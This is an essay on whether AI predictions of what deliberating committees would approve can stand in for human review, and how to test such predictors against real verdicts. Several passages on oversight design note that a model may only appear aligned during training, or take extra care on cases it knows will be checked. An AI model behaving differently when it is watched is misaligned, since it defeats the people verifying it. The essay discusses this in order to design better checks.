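Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) begins with what is good for one person, as judged by a fully informed version of that person. His example is a traveler called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The theory uses what the informed self would want for the actual self because a Lonnie who knew everything might want quite different things for his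 own life. Philosophers call this an *ideal advisor* theory. For moral questions about a whole society, Railton asks what people would rationally approve of if they had full information and counted everyone's interests equally.

Yudkowsky proposed something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a powerful AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help him would give him box B. *Extrapolation* means working out such wishes in much harder cases, where the person's values might also develop. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should act only where the extrapolated wishes agree sufficiently.

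On these theories, the verdict that matters is always hypothetical, because no transplant service can convene Firth's observers. A real committee then has no special claim to be the standard. Its members are tired and only partly informed, so a good forecast of what they would think under better conditions might come closer to the ideal. But that forecast is much harder to check than a forecast of their actual verdict, which the committee can test by meeting.

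Under Bridgers's own, more modest definition, approval under the best conditions is necessary but not sufficient for an action to fit human values.

### Whose ideal, and under what conditions?

All of these accounts work only if "fully informed" describes a definite state of mind. Several philosophers have argued that it does not, for reasons similar to Steiner's complaint about reading lists.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by having the person consider the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. David Velleman replied in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can be presented in many ways, and that these may move a person differently. The committee could learn from a table, or from a film about one patient, how many patients die while waiting, and both would be accurate. Learning more facts doesn't help one choose how to present the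 facts one already has.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considered what an advisor would have to know to compare lives. Knowing what a life is like seems to require something like living it. If the advisor lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change her experience of the later ones. She can't find out what it is like to grow up knowing only one small village if she already remembers living in Paris. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but then her verdict may depend on how she reacts to recovering them all at once, and it isn't clear why that reaction should have authority. Sobel also worried that a vastly improved self might see an ordinary human life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and give advice to match.

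Connie Rosati developed a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Appreciating a life from the inside requires a particular character with particular concerns. Someone who hates risk and someone who loves it would experience the same life differently, and no one can have both characters at once. An advisor who had somehow absorbed every perspective might be so unlike the patient she advises that he could reasonably ask why her advice should decide what is good for him.

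A fully informed member of the kidney committee would have to know what it is like to spend six years on dialysis and what it is like to be 25 and newly ill, without the memory of one experience affecting the other. Real members can approach this by listening to patients. But which patient they hear first and how well each one speaks may affect the result, and the idealization was supposed to remove such influences.

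Joe Carlsmith brings these worries together in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which criticizes the view that what a person should value depends on what some idealized version of that person would value. There are many ways to idealize someone, they may lead to different values, and the view does not seem to determine which one to use. Asking the idealized self which procedure to use raises the same problem, because different idealized selves may recommend different procedures. The person's present self could also recommend different procedures, depending on how the question is worded. Carlsmith concludes that the person has to choose at some point. Idealized selves may still be worth consulting, but the person has to decide how much their advice should count.

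A defender of ideal advisor theories can accept some vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man has to lose to become bald, yet some men clearly are bald. Likewise, almost any reasonable way of informing people might lead them to reject a rule of selling kidneys to the highest bidder, even if there is no fact about whether they would prefer rule A to rule B. This reply is reasonable, but an AI would mostly need the theory's help with close questions, where the theory is least likely to give a definite answer.

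Steiner denied in *Goodhart: Endgame* that people have one set of true values, and so has no reason to expect a definite answer there either. Someone who thinks moral facts exist independently of what anyone wants might expect one, but could still treat a committee's verdict as fallible evidence of that answer.

### Acting without a single verdict

If there is no single verdict to predict, the AI can estimate how likely each possible verdict is. It might report that a committee of this kind would approve the kidney rule 60% of the time. That is more informative than a bare "approve", and it shows the service that the question is close.

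The forecast should also separate two reasons for a figure like 60%. Suppose the AI considers five fair briefings. In one case, the committee would approve the rule 60% of the time whichever briefing it read. In the other, it would approve 95% of the time after any of three briefings and 7.5% of the time after either of the other two, which also averages 60%. In the first case, the committee is nearly evenly divided, and more forecasting won't change that. In the second, it usually reaches a clear decision, but the briefing determines which one, so the service should find out how the briefings differ. If, for example, two of them mention a side effect that the others leave out, the service can correct the omission. If they differ only in emphasis, it has found a real case of the problem Steiner described.

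Predicted review has a clear advantage here. No transplant service could hold enough meetings to compare five briefings properly, especially since members who have read one cannot judge the next as if they hadn't. An AI could compare hundreds if its forecasts are good enough, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each briefing should get in the average.

The service would also have to choose how likely approval must be before it acts. It might accept 60% for an easily reversible six-month trial and require 95% for a permanent change. It cannot get these thresholds from the forecast, because they depend on how bad it would be to adopt a rule people would reject and how bad it would be to delay one they would approve.

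A more cautious approach is to act only where many reasonable idealizations converge. Yudkowsky's proposal includes this requirement, which resembles Steiner's advice to stay where different models of a person agree. It avoids relying on one questionable choice of briefing. But it should not require single votes under each briefing to be unanimous. If a committee would approve a rule 90% of the time under each of five briefings, five independent votes would all approve it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Comparing the forecast odds of approval under each briefing avoids rejecting a widely supported rule because of one unlucky vote.

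How often the idealizations converge also depends on how many the AI considers. They may agree easily if it includes only briefings written by transplant surgeons, but they may agree on almost nothing if it includes every kind of person under every condition that anyone has called ideal. Keeping the present rule because the idealizations disagree about the new one is not neutral, since patients who would have gained more years of life continue to lose out. The present rule might also have failed if the service had tested it in the same way, and the service would still have to give each new kidney to someone.

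## What would show that the predictions are accurate

An estimate that a committee would approve the kidney rule 60% of the time is useful only if the AI's estimates are reliable. Bridgers asked Steiner how anyone would know, and her own answer was that people would have to check in some way.

### Checking the predictor instead of every decision

Needing people to test a predictor is different from needing them for every decision. Doctors need to compare a new blood test with biopsies in a few hundred patients to find out whether it works, but if it does, they can use it alone for most later patients. Similarly, Bridgers can be right that some real committees have to meet even if Steiner is right that most do not.

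*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for research with human participants. Researchers first use people's answers to adjust and test an AI's estimates, and they rely on the AI only if its estimates pass. The method covers averages, such as the average answer in each group of an experiment, but not the spread of individual answers or safety-critical claims that nobody has independently checked with people.

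A test like this finds the predictor's errors but not the committee's. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) would require a developer who trains an AI with simulated human judges to show that both kinds of error are limited. If committees are wrong in at most 3% of cases and the AI mispredicts them in at most 2%, its forecasts are wrong in at most 5%.

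Buhl and colleagues suggest checking human judgment against known answers in fields such as mathematics. But they exclude questions that involve value judgments, so the check does not help with the kidney rule.

### A blind test against real committees

A health service that uses AI to decide which patient to call in first for a scan could test its predictor like this:

1. The service fixes how it selects committee members, what they read, how long they talk and how they vote.
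2. It defines the cases that the test should cover, such as all scan decisions in the coming year.
3. The AI records its forecast for every decision, as a probability of approval, in a file that nobody can change.
4. The service then draws a random sample of these decisions for real review.
5. Committees judge the sampled cases without seeing the forecasts or learning what the AI did.
6. For some of these cases, a second committee gives its own verdict without knowing the first.
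7. Someone independent of the AI's developer compares the forecasts with the verdicts.

The AI has to make its forecasts before anyone draws the sample, so that it cannot take more care over the cases people will check. Hiding the forecasts from the committee members prevents them from following the AI. The sample should also come from decisions the AI would actually take, because choosing the draft with the best forecast tends to favor drafts that the predictor overrates.

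*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that if researchers define the full set of cases and sample from it at random, they can estimate the AI's accuracy over the whole set, with a margin of error. This works even if the AI has memorized some of the cases, as long as the researchers measure accuracy on cases they did not use to tune it.

### Scoring the forecasts

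A predictor is *calibrated* if things happen as often as it forecasts. When it gives many proposals an 80% chance of approval, the committee should approve about 80% of them. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability of approval, and *o* is 1 if the committee approves and 0 if it rejects. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a committee reviews ten proposals and approves four of the first five and one of the last five.

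| Predictor | First five | Last five | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% each | 50% each | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 80% each | 20% each | Yes | 0.16 |
| C | 100% each | 0% each | No | 0.20 |

Predictor A is calibrated but does not distinguish between proposals. B and C both favor the correct outcome on eight of the ten, but C forecasts with certainty every time, so its two mistakes count more heavily against it. A service that acted whenever the forecast was above 95% would have acted on none of B's forecasts and five of C's, including one for a proposal the committee rejected. In practice, ten cases are far too few to judge calibration. Even if 80% is the correct forecast for each of 100 proposals, the number approved could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88.

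A perfect predictor would not score zero if the committees themselves are unpredictable. When a committee has a probability *q* of approving a case, the best forecast is *q*, and its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*). Two committees disagree on that case with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is exactly twice as much. Therefore

best possible Brier score = (1 − self-agreement) ÷ 2

This holds on average even when *q* differs from case to case, so the test's second committee provides a benchmark. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, so the best possible score was 0.115. Forecasting the average acceptance rate of 22.7% for every paper would have scored 0.175. A useful predictor would score between the two, and one that scored 0.12 would capture nearly everything predictable about the verdicts. If it scored well below 0.115 on a large sample, the organizers should suspect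 that the committees had seen its forecasts.

### Comparing the AI with another human judge

Researchers have developed tests for the similar question of whether an AI can replace one of several human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that person and the AI match the remaining raters. The AI passes if it does about as well as the person or better in at least half of the comparisons, with some allowance for its lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

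Their test needs the same people to rate every example, which would be difficult when committee members change. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI's rating, and measures how much the agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may grow to 0.44, so agreement with the AI included has to stay above 0.56.

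Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The AI passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations they tested, and in 47.3% when each model used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough for the test. If the health service treated each committee's verdict as one rating, it could run this test on about 100 cases with three committees per case, which would take about 300 meetings.

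Passing the test would show that, on typical cases, the AI agrees with committees about as well as another committee does. But an AI that shares the committees' mistakes would also pass, and Omar and colleagues warn that an AI can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters.

Errors that fall mainly on one group can do damage even when overall accuracy is high. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, AI labels that were 90% accurate replaced human labels in a statistical analysis. The estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A predictor could likewise be right about 90% of scan decisions but make most of its mistakes at the expense of older patients. The service should therefore score its forecasts separately for each age group.

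The service can also use real verdicts to correct the AI's average forecasts. Suppose the AI's approval forecasts average 81% across all older patients' cases. In the reviewed sample of those cases, the forecasts average 80%, but committees approve 70%. The service can subtract the 10-point difference and estimate that committees would approve 71% of all older patients' cases. Hullman and colleagues favor this type of correction over treating AI answers as interchangeable with human ones. However, the corrected average does not show which unreviewed decisions were wrong.

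### Christiano's test

Christiano suggested another comparison when he proposed counterfactual oversight. A service would record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and compare how well an AI and an unaided person predict their conclusion. If the AI predicts it better, Christiano thinks the objection to automating that decision becomes substantially weaker.

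Suppose an AI and a doctor on call each judge the same 200 cases. Both match the committee's eventual verdict in 140 cases, only the AI does in 30, only the doctor does in 10, and neither does in 20. In total, the AI matches the verdict in 170 cases and the doctor matches it in 150. The evidence that the AI is more accurate comes from the 40 cases in which only one of them matched, and a split of 30 to 10 would be unlikely if they were equally accurate.

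This is a good test for decisions that a hurried person would otherwise make alone. Its main weakness is that a doctor on the ward can notice things that nobody writes down. If the AI and the doctor in the test both judge from the written record, the AI could score higher and still do worse than a doctor who has met the patient. The test is also less relevant to the kidney rule, where the forecast would replace a committee that deliberates for two days. It also uses the result of long deliberation as the standard, which Steiner would not accept without further argument.

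### How many reviews it takes

An average score can be excellent even if the AI makes a terrible mistake once in every 10,000 decisions. To limit such mistakes, the service has to review enough decisions to have a good chance of finding one. If the true error rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent random reviews is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *r* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* reviews without an error, the service can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

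To show that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the service needs 30,000 reviews without an error, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. If the reviews found one error, it would need about 47,000 in total, which would take 13 years. Even a predictor with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 would have about a 26% chance of making at least one error in the first 30,000 reviews.

The number of reviews needed depends on the error rate, not on how many decisions the AI makes. A service that makes a thousand decisions a day needs the same 30,000 reviews as one that makes a million. But an error rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 100 errors a day for the larger service.

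The service also has to decide what counts as an error. If a committee would approve a decision only 80% of the time, even a perfect predictor will often appear wrong. It would make more sense to count only decisions that committees clearly reject, and to have a second and then a third committee confirm each apparent error. Two committees would not be enough if each has a 1% chance of rejecting a good decision, because both would do so in 1 case in 10,000, which is the same rate the service is trying to rule out. This adds little work, since the extra committees meet only after a rejection.

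Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers need other ways to show that the cars are safe.

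### Reviewing important cases more often

A service can use its reviews better by *oversampling*, which means giving important cases a higher chance of review. Suppose that 1% of a million daily scan decisions involve a possible emergency. With ten random reviews a day, a committee would see one of these cases about every ten days. Showing that the error rate among them is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 reviews, or 82 years at that pace. If the service reserves five of its ten daily reviews for these cases, the 3,000 reviews take 600 days.

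But committees then review about half as many routine decisions, so it takes about twice as long to establish the same limit on routine errors. The service also has to weight the results by how common each type of case is. If committees find errors in 2% of the emergency cases they review and 0.1% of the routine ones, the overall error rate is about 0.12% (0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%), far below the simple average of 1.05%.

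Oversampling important cases for human review works only if someone can recognize them beforehand. If the AI sorts the cases and mistakes an emergency for a routine one, people are also less likely to review that mistake.

In *active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano asks whether the predictions could help people choose what to review. He worries most about errors in situations that people rarely or never examine, because nobody corrects them. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* suggests consulting people when several predictors disagree. The system could look for likely future disagreements and ask about them early, to avoid pausing during an urgent decision. This could reveal some unfamiliar cases long before a random sample would, but it fails when all the predictors make the same mistake.

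### New proposals and changing values

Random reviews measure the predictor's accuracy only on the kinds of cases they include. If surgeons start transplanting kidneys from gene-edited pigs next year, thousands of correct forecasts about scan appointments will be poor evidence of how well it predicts decisions about the waiting list for human kidneys.

Only one of 53 studies comparing AI with human participants used new scenarios, according to a review that Hullman and colleagues cite. In the other studies, the AI's training data may have included the original experiments or their results. A better test would train the predictor on verdicts up to a certain date and then have it forecast the first verdicts about a technology that appeared afterwards. Success with several such technologies would be some evidence that the predictor can handle the next one, though the next one might raise a different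 kind of question.

Values can also change, so old reviews become less relevant. If the service uses only the past year's verdicts, at ten reviews a day it has 3,650. Even if those reviews found no errors, they could not show that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,200. A major update to the AI would also restart the count, because the earlier reviews tested a different predictor.

To find out what has changed, the service could send some old cases to new committees. If the new verdicts differ from the old ones more than committees normally disagree, people's values have probably shifted. If the verdicts are the same but the AI's forecasts have changed, the AI has drifted.

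Buhl and colleagues also warn that a model may merely appear aligned during training, which would undermine guarantees based on its behavior in training. Comparing the results of the random reviews with those of announced tests could reveal this, unless the model behaves differently only in rare cases.

### When fewer reviews would be enough

Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Average performance is then what matters, and developers can correct the AI before its mistakes add up to serious harm. He measures the possible damage by ρ*k*, where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost and *k* is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect. His goal is for the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a fully aligned AI, to grow no faster than

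ρ*k*√*T*

Under this limit, the average loss per decision falls as the AI makes more decisions, and is at most half as large after four times as many. Mathematicians have proved results like this only for models simpler than neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks too.

Scan appointments could fit this description if a wrong decision costs a patient at most a few hours and the service retrains the AI every week. At a million decisions a day and one error in 10,000, about 700 patients a week would wait longer than they should. The kidney rule does not fit, because a single decision affects everyone on the list and retraining the AI cannot bring back a kidney already given to someone else. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when even a few errors can cause great harm.

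Christiano adds that many small decisions can still add up to great harm if people do not understand what the AI is doing. For example, each scan appointment might look reasonable while older patients wait a little longer every month. Committees should therefore also review monthly waiting times for each age group.

The health service might begin with 100 reviews of scan decisions a day. It could reasonably cut this to ten if, after a year, the forecasts' Brier scores were close to the best possible for every age group and committees had found no serious errors. Finding no serious errors in those 36,500 reviews would imply a rate below about 1 in 12,000. The service should increase the number of reviews again after a major update to the AI, when a new kind of case appears, or when the scores get worse.

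The transplant service could never build up a comparable record for its allocation rules. If it changes them four times a year and every forecast over ten years is right, it has 40 correct forecasts, and the error rate could still be as high as 7%. The AI can help choose which drafts to put before the committee, but skipping the vote would save little, because four two-day meetings of twelve people take 96 working days a year.

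## How well AI systems predict human and group judgments so far

A test could justify replacing a committee's meeting with an AI forecast only if the AI predicted a verdict that real people reached after discussion, and if that verdict was not in its training data. None of the studies discussed here meets both conditions, but they show how well AI handles parts of the task, from predicting one person's survey answers to simulating a three-day public deliberation.

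### Predicting one person's answers

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views. They also took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave a language model what each person had said in the interview and asked it to answer the survey as that person would.

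The 2024 version became known for an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this is a normalized figure. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and they now report the raw figures:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
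| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| AI given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| AI given the interview | 69.4% |
| AI given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Normalizing makes a weak method look strong. Giving everyone the most common answer uses no information about the individual, yet it would score 75% on the normalized scale (59.3 ÷ 79.5). A more informative measure is how far the AI moves from that method's score toward people's own consistency. It covers about 5% of that distance with demographic facts and about two thirds with interviews and surveys.

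Some of that success comes from looking up answers in the interviews, which directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions for five economic games in which people divided or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Members of a kidney committee also have to trade one person's gain against another's, so their votes may be harder to predict than their survey answers.

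*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker results on new questions. A digital twin is an AI model of a particular person, here a language model given that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

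The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model with only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The extra questions about each person therefore added almost nothing to the score. They helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was still only 0.20 on average, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

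The two studies differ in several ways, including the model and the information it had about each person. Peng and colleagues also note that their correlations compare different people on the same question, while those in the earlier digital-twin study compare the same person's answers across questions. A model can score better on the earlier measure just by knowing that nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others. The choice of questions probably matters too. An AI that has read a long interview with a person can predict their answers to familiar questions about religion or politics fairly well, but a vote on transplants from gene-edited pigs is more like the new questions on which the twins did badly.

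### Predicting how many people agree, or which people

An AI can predict how many people will support a rule without knowing which people will. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people favor the new kidney rule. One predictor picks 60 of the 100 at random and forecasts that only they will approve. It gets the total right, but on average it is right about only 52% of the individuals (0.6² + 0.4²). Another predictor forecasts that everyone will approve. It is right about 60 people, but its total is off by 40 percentage points.

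*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) argues that a good match with an opinion poll does not show that an AI has simulated the people in it. The paper's simulated panels also distorted the totals. Answers that a moderate share of people chose tended to disappear, while the most prominent answers became nearly universal.

Simulating individuals may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict totals. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared a small OpenAI model's answers with those from a large American survey on 84 policy questions. The model did better when asked directly what share of people would give each answer than when it posed as individual respondents.

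A transplant service might need either kind of prediction. If it draws eleven members at random from a public that favors the rule by 60% to 40%, most of the eleven will favor it about 75% of the time before discussion. An AI that knows only the public's average view cannot predict the majority more accurately than that. Once the service has chosen the members, the AI has to know something about them to determine whether most of them favor the rule. Steiner's committee function describes a given group, so it needs this more difficult kind of prediction.

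Simulated people do not always get group averages right either. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' twins were about as accurate as the average from a survey of ten real people.

### Predicting a considered judgment from a quick one

Christiano and Steiner want AI to predict what people would conclude after careful thought, which may differ from what they say at first. An early attempt at this was *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project by the research organization Ought and researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which led to a technical report in 2018. They chose tasks on which a person can guess at once but needs research to be confident. The tasks were to estimate unfamiliar quantities, evaluate machine learning papers, and judge political claims, such as Mitt Romney's statement in 2012 that as governor he had cut the Massachusetts government, not just slowed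 its growth.

The main difficulty was the time needed to collect examples. A single slow judgment could take five hours, so 1,000 of them could take 5,000 hours. The researchers therefore collected many quick judgments and a few slow ones. They trained models to predict the slow judgments, with the quick ones as additional, less reliable evidence. This can work well if quick answers are merely noisy versions of slow ones. But if research tends to overturn people's first impressions, more quick answers mostly train the model to predict those mistaken impressions.

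Ought also wanted models to recognize unfamiliar cases and act cautiously on them, such as by asking a person. It called the project a first step, and its summary describes the method but gives no accuracy figures. The project is therefore better evidence that the problem is hard than that it can be solved. The problem is harder still for committees, because twelve people who meet for two eight-hour days spend 192 hours on one verdict. At that rate, 5,000 hours would produce only 26 verdicts.

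Later work has tested whether simulated people change their answers as real people do when they receive new information. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), both groups answer the same questions before and after reading the same balanced briefing. The simulated answers may shift much as people's do, shift too far, hardly move, or move the wrong way. On questions about social outgroups, people became more moderate after the briefing, while answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction.

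*DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often shift substantially during deliberative polls. An AI could therefore predict everyone's initial answers perfectly and still be wrong about their answers after deliberation, and that error could change the verdict.

### The Habermas Machine

One system already uses predictions of this kind to help real groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a statement that the members of a small group can all endorse, in these steps:

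1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and selects the winners. Under this rule, nearly identical drafts cannot split the vote.
5. The real people rank the selected drafts and criticize the winner. The system then writes and selects new drafts in response.

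The system uses predicted votes to choose what to show people, who then vote themselves. A transplant service could similarly use it to narrow 1,000 possible rules to a handful for the committee.

In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the AI system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. The 56% figure depends on how well the system writes as well as how accurately it predicts rankings, so it does not measure predictive accuracy alone. The participants' rankings were new, so the system could not have learned them in training. But participants did not talk to each other, and the system predicted each person's private preferences.

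In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues had 50 groups criticize a statement, then compared the machine's revisions with and without access to those criticisms. Participants ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length, so the criticisms contained useful information that the machine had not inferred from the original opinions. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) explores whether AI could supply such information too, by training language models to speak for particular participants in this kind of exercise.

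Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that a high ranking does not show people have reasoned their way to agreement, because the machine may have found wording that everyone can tolerate. This criticism is fair if the machine replaces deliberation. It matters less if a service uses the machine only to choose drafts, because the committee can still discuss whether the wording hides a disagreement.

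### Forecasting the decisions of real committees

Scientific peer review offers thousands of real group decisions to test AI against. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) simulated the review of 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. An AI wrote reviews from several perspectives, such as a theorist's or an empiricist's, and replied on behalf of the paper's authors. A simulated chair then recommended a decision. The best version matched the conference's decision to accept or reject on 81.8% of papers. The average human reviewer matched it on 83.9%, but had an advantage because the human reviews had influenced the decision. Simpler models trained for the task matched it on 55.8% to 65.4%.

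The sample was probably easier to judge than the conference's full set of papers. It included all 593 papers chosen for a talk or a spotlight, but only 300 of the 3,115 accepted as posters. Talk and spotlight papers therefore made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% at the conference. The reviews and decisions are also public, so some of them could have been in a model's training data unless that data ended before they were published.

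Accuracy depended heavily on how the system combined the simulated reviews. The most accurate single reviewer was right on 71.9% of papers, a majority vote of the simulated reviewers on 75.1%, and the simulated chair on 81.8%. A developer who simulates a committee therefore has to choose a procedure as well as a model, and can learn which procedure works best only by comparing the results with real decisions.

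*AI as UNHRC decision-maker*, a summary of a working paper, reports an even larger effect in a study of appointments by the United Nations Human Rights Council. The study tested 12 language models on 168 real selections of independent experts. Each model chose a candidate directly and also simulated a panel whose members voted. The two methods produced different winners in 46% of the selections. The simulated panelists tended to vote for candidates of their own region or gender, so the result depended on the makeup of the panel.

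When two methods choose different winners, at most one can match the real panel. The two methods agreed 54% of the time, so their average accuracy could be at most 77% (54% + half of 46%), and only if both were right whenever they agreed and one was right whenever they disagreed. A majority vote of all 12 models agreed with the real panels only half as often as the best single model did. The models had similar biases, so their errors did not cancel out.

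Some of the models also remembered the answers. When researchers asked them to name the person the UN had really appointed, without showing them the candidates, they were right in 2% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. According to the summary, memory did not drive the results, because models with good and bad recall chose equally well-qualified candidates. But memory may still have helped them pick the same person as the real panel, which is what matters for prediction.

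Court rulings are another public record of group decisions, and the choice of cases can also distort results here. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, mentions early studies of the European Court of Human Rights that used too many cases against one country, such as Ukraine. A program trained on those cases may learn how the court treats that country and predict rulings on others poorly.

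### Simulating the discussion itself

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a simulated citizens' assembly in which a language model votes on behalf of people with profiles drawn from census data. Researchers then train an AI's preferences to match the vote shares. This method uses predicted review in place of human review, so its quality depends on how accurately the simulation reflects the way real people would vote.

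*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of such a simulation. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the arguments, and after a three-day meeting.

Jang and colleagues simulated 498 people with each of six language models, using real survey records of their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table gives the share in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

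| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Six AI models | 28.7% to 89.0% | 34.0% to 63.3% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. On average, the simulations missed the panel's final figure by about 18 percentage points. A forecast that assumed nobody would change their mind would have been 57.0%, a miss of 2.2 points. That forecast requires a real survey of the panel, but a survey is much cheaper than bringing people together for three days.

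The simulated discussions also did not work like real ones. Jang and colleagues repeated them with simulated citizens who never saw what the others wrote, and the final shares differed by at most 9 points. In another test, each simulated citizen read an argument against its current position. In every model, fewer switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When the argument was presented as the simulated citizen's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% switched. A simulated transcript in which participants answer each other politely and change their minds may therefore be weak evidence of how people would influence each other.

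The simulations were inaccurate even though all six models gave the real outcome when the researchers asked for it directly. When the researchers gave the power plant a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel. A test on past cases can therefore mislead, because a model asked only for the panel's decision would have scored perfectly by recalling it, without predicting anything.

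The simulation lacked the real event's moderators and expert presentations, and five facts reveal little about a person. Park and colleagues' results suggest that long interviews would help. When Jang and colleagues told each simulated citizen how the real person had first answered, the results came closer to the panel's, mostly because the simulated citizens then stuck to those answers. The study also covered only one poll in one country, so it does not show that every simulation would fail.

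### Too little variety and too much agreement

Flechtner's study covers more topics, comparing AI discussions with survey data from 12 real citizens' assemblies on subjects such as climate policy and healthcare. It doesn't predict what any assembly decided. Groups of five AI participants discussed each topic, using 11 combinations of models. Their discussions scored about as well as human ones on a standard measure of justification and respect.

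The AI participants' opinions varied much less than people's. The average distance between two sets of survey answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for the AI groups. Discussion brought people's views slightly closer together but moved the AI participants' views slightly apart.

Flechtner also measured whether participants who saw the considerations alike ranked the policies alike, using the Deliberative Reason Index:

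DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |*c* − *p*|

For each pair of participants, *c* is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and *p* is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. A pair's index is 1 when *c* and *p* are equal, and 0 when, for example, *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.3. People can therefore score highly and still disagree about the policy, as long as their disagreement follows from how they rated the considerations. Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in the real assemblies. In the AI groups, it rose by only about 0.03, even with instructions on how to deliberate well, and fell on ethically contested topics such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

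Starting with more varied views did not fix this. In a small trial, Flechtner gave the AI participants value profiles based on real assembly members' answers. Their views then started further apart than people's do, but discussion did not improve the index.

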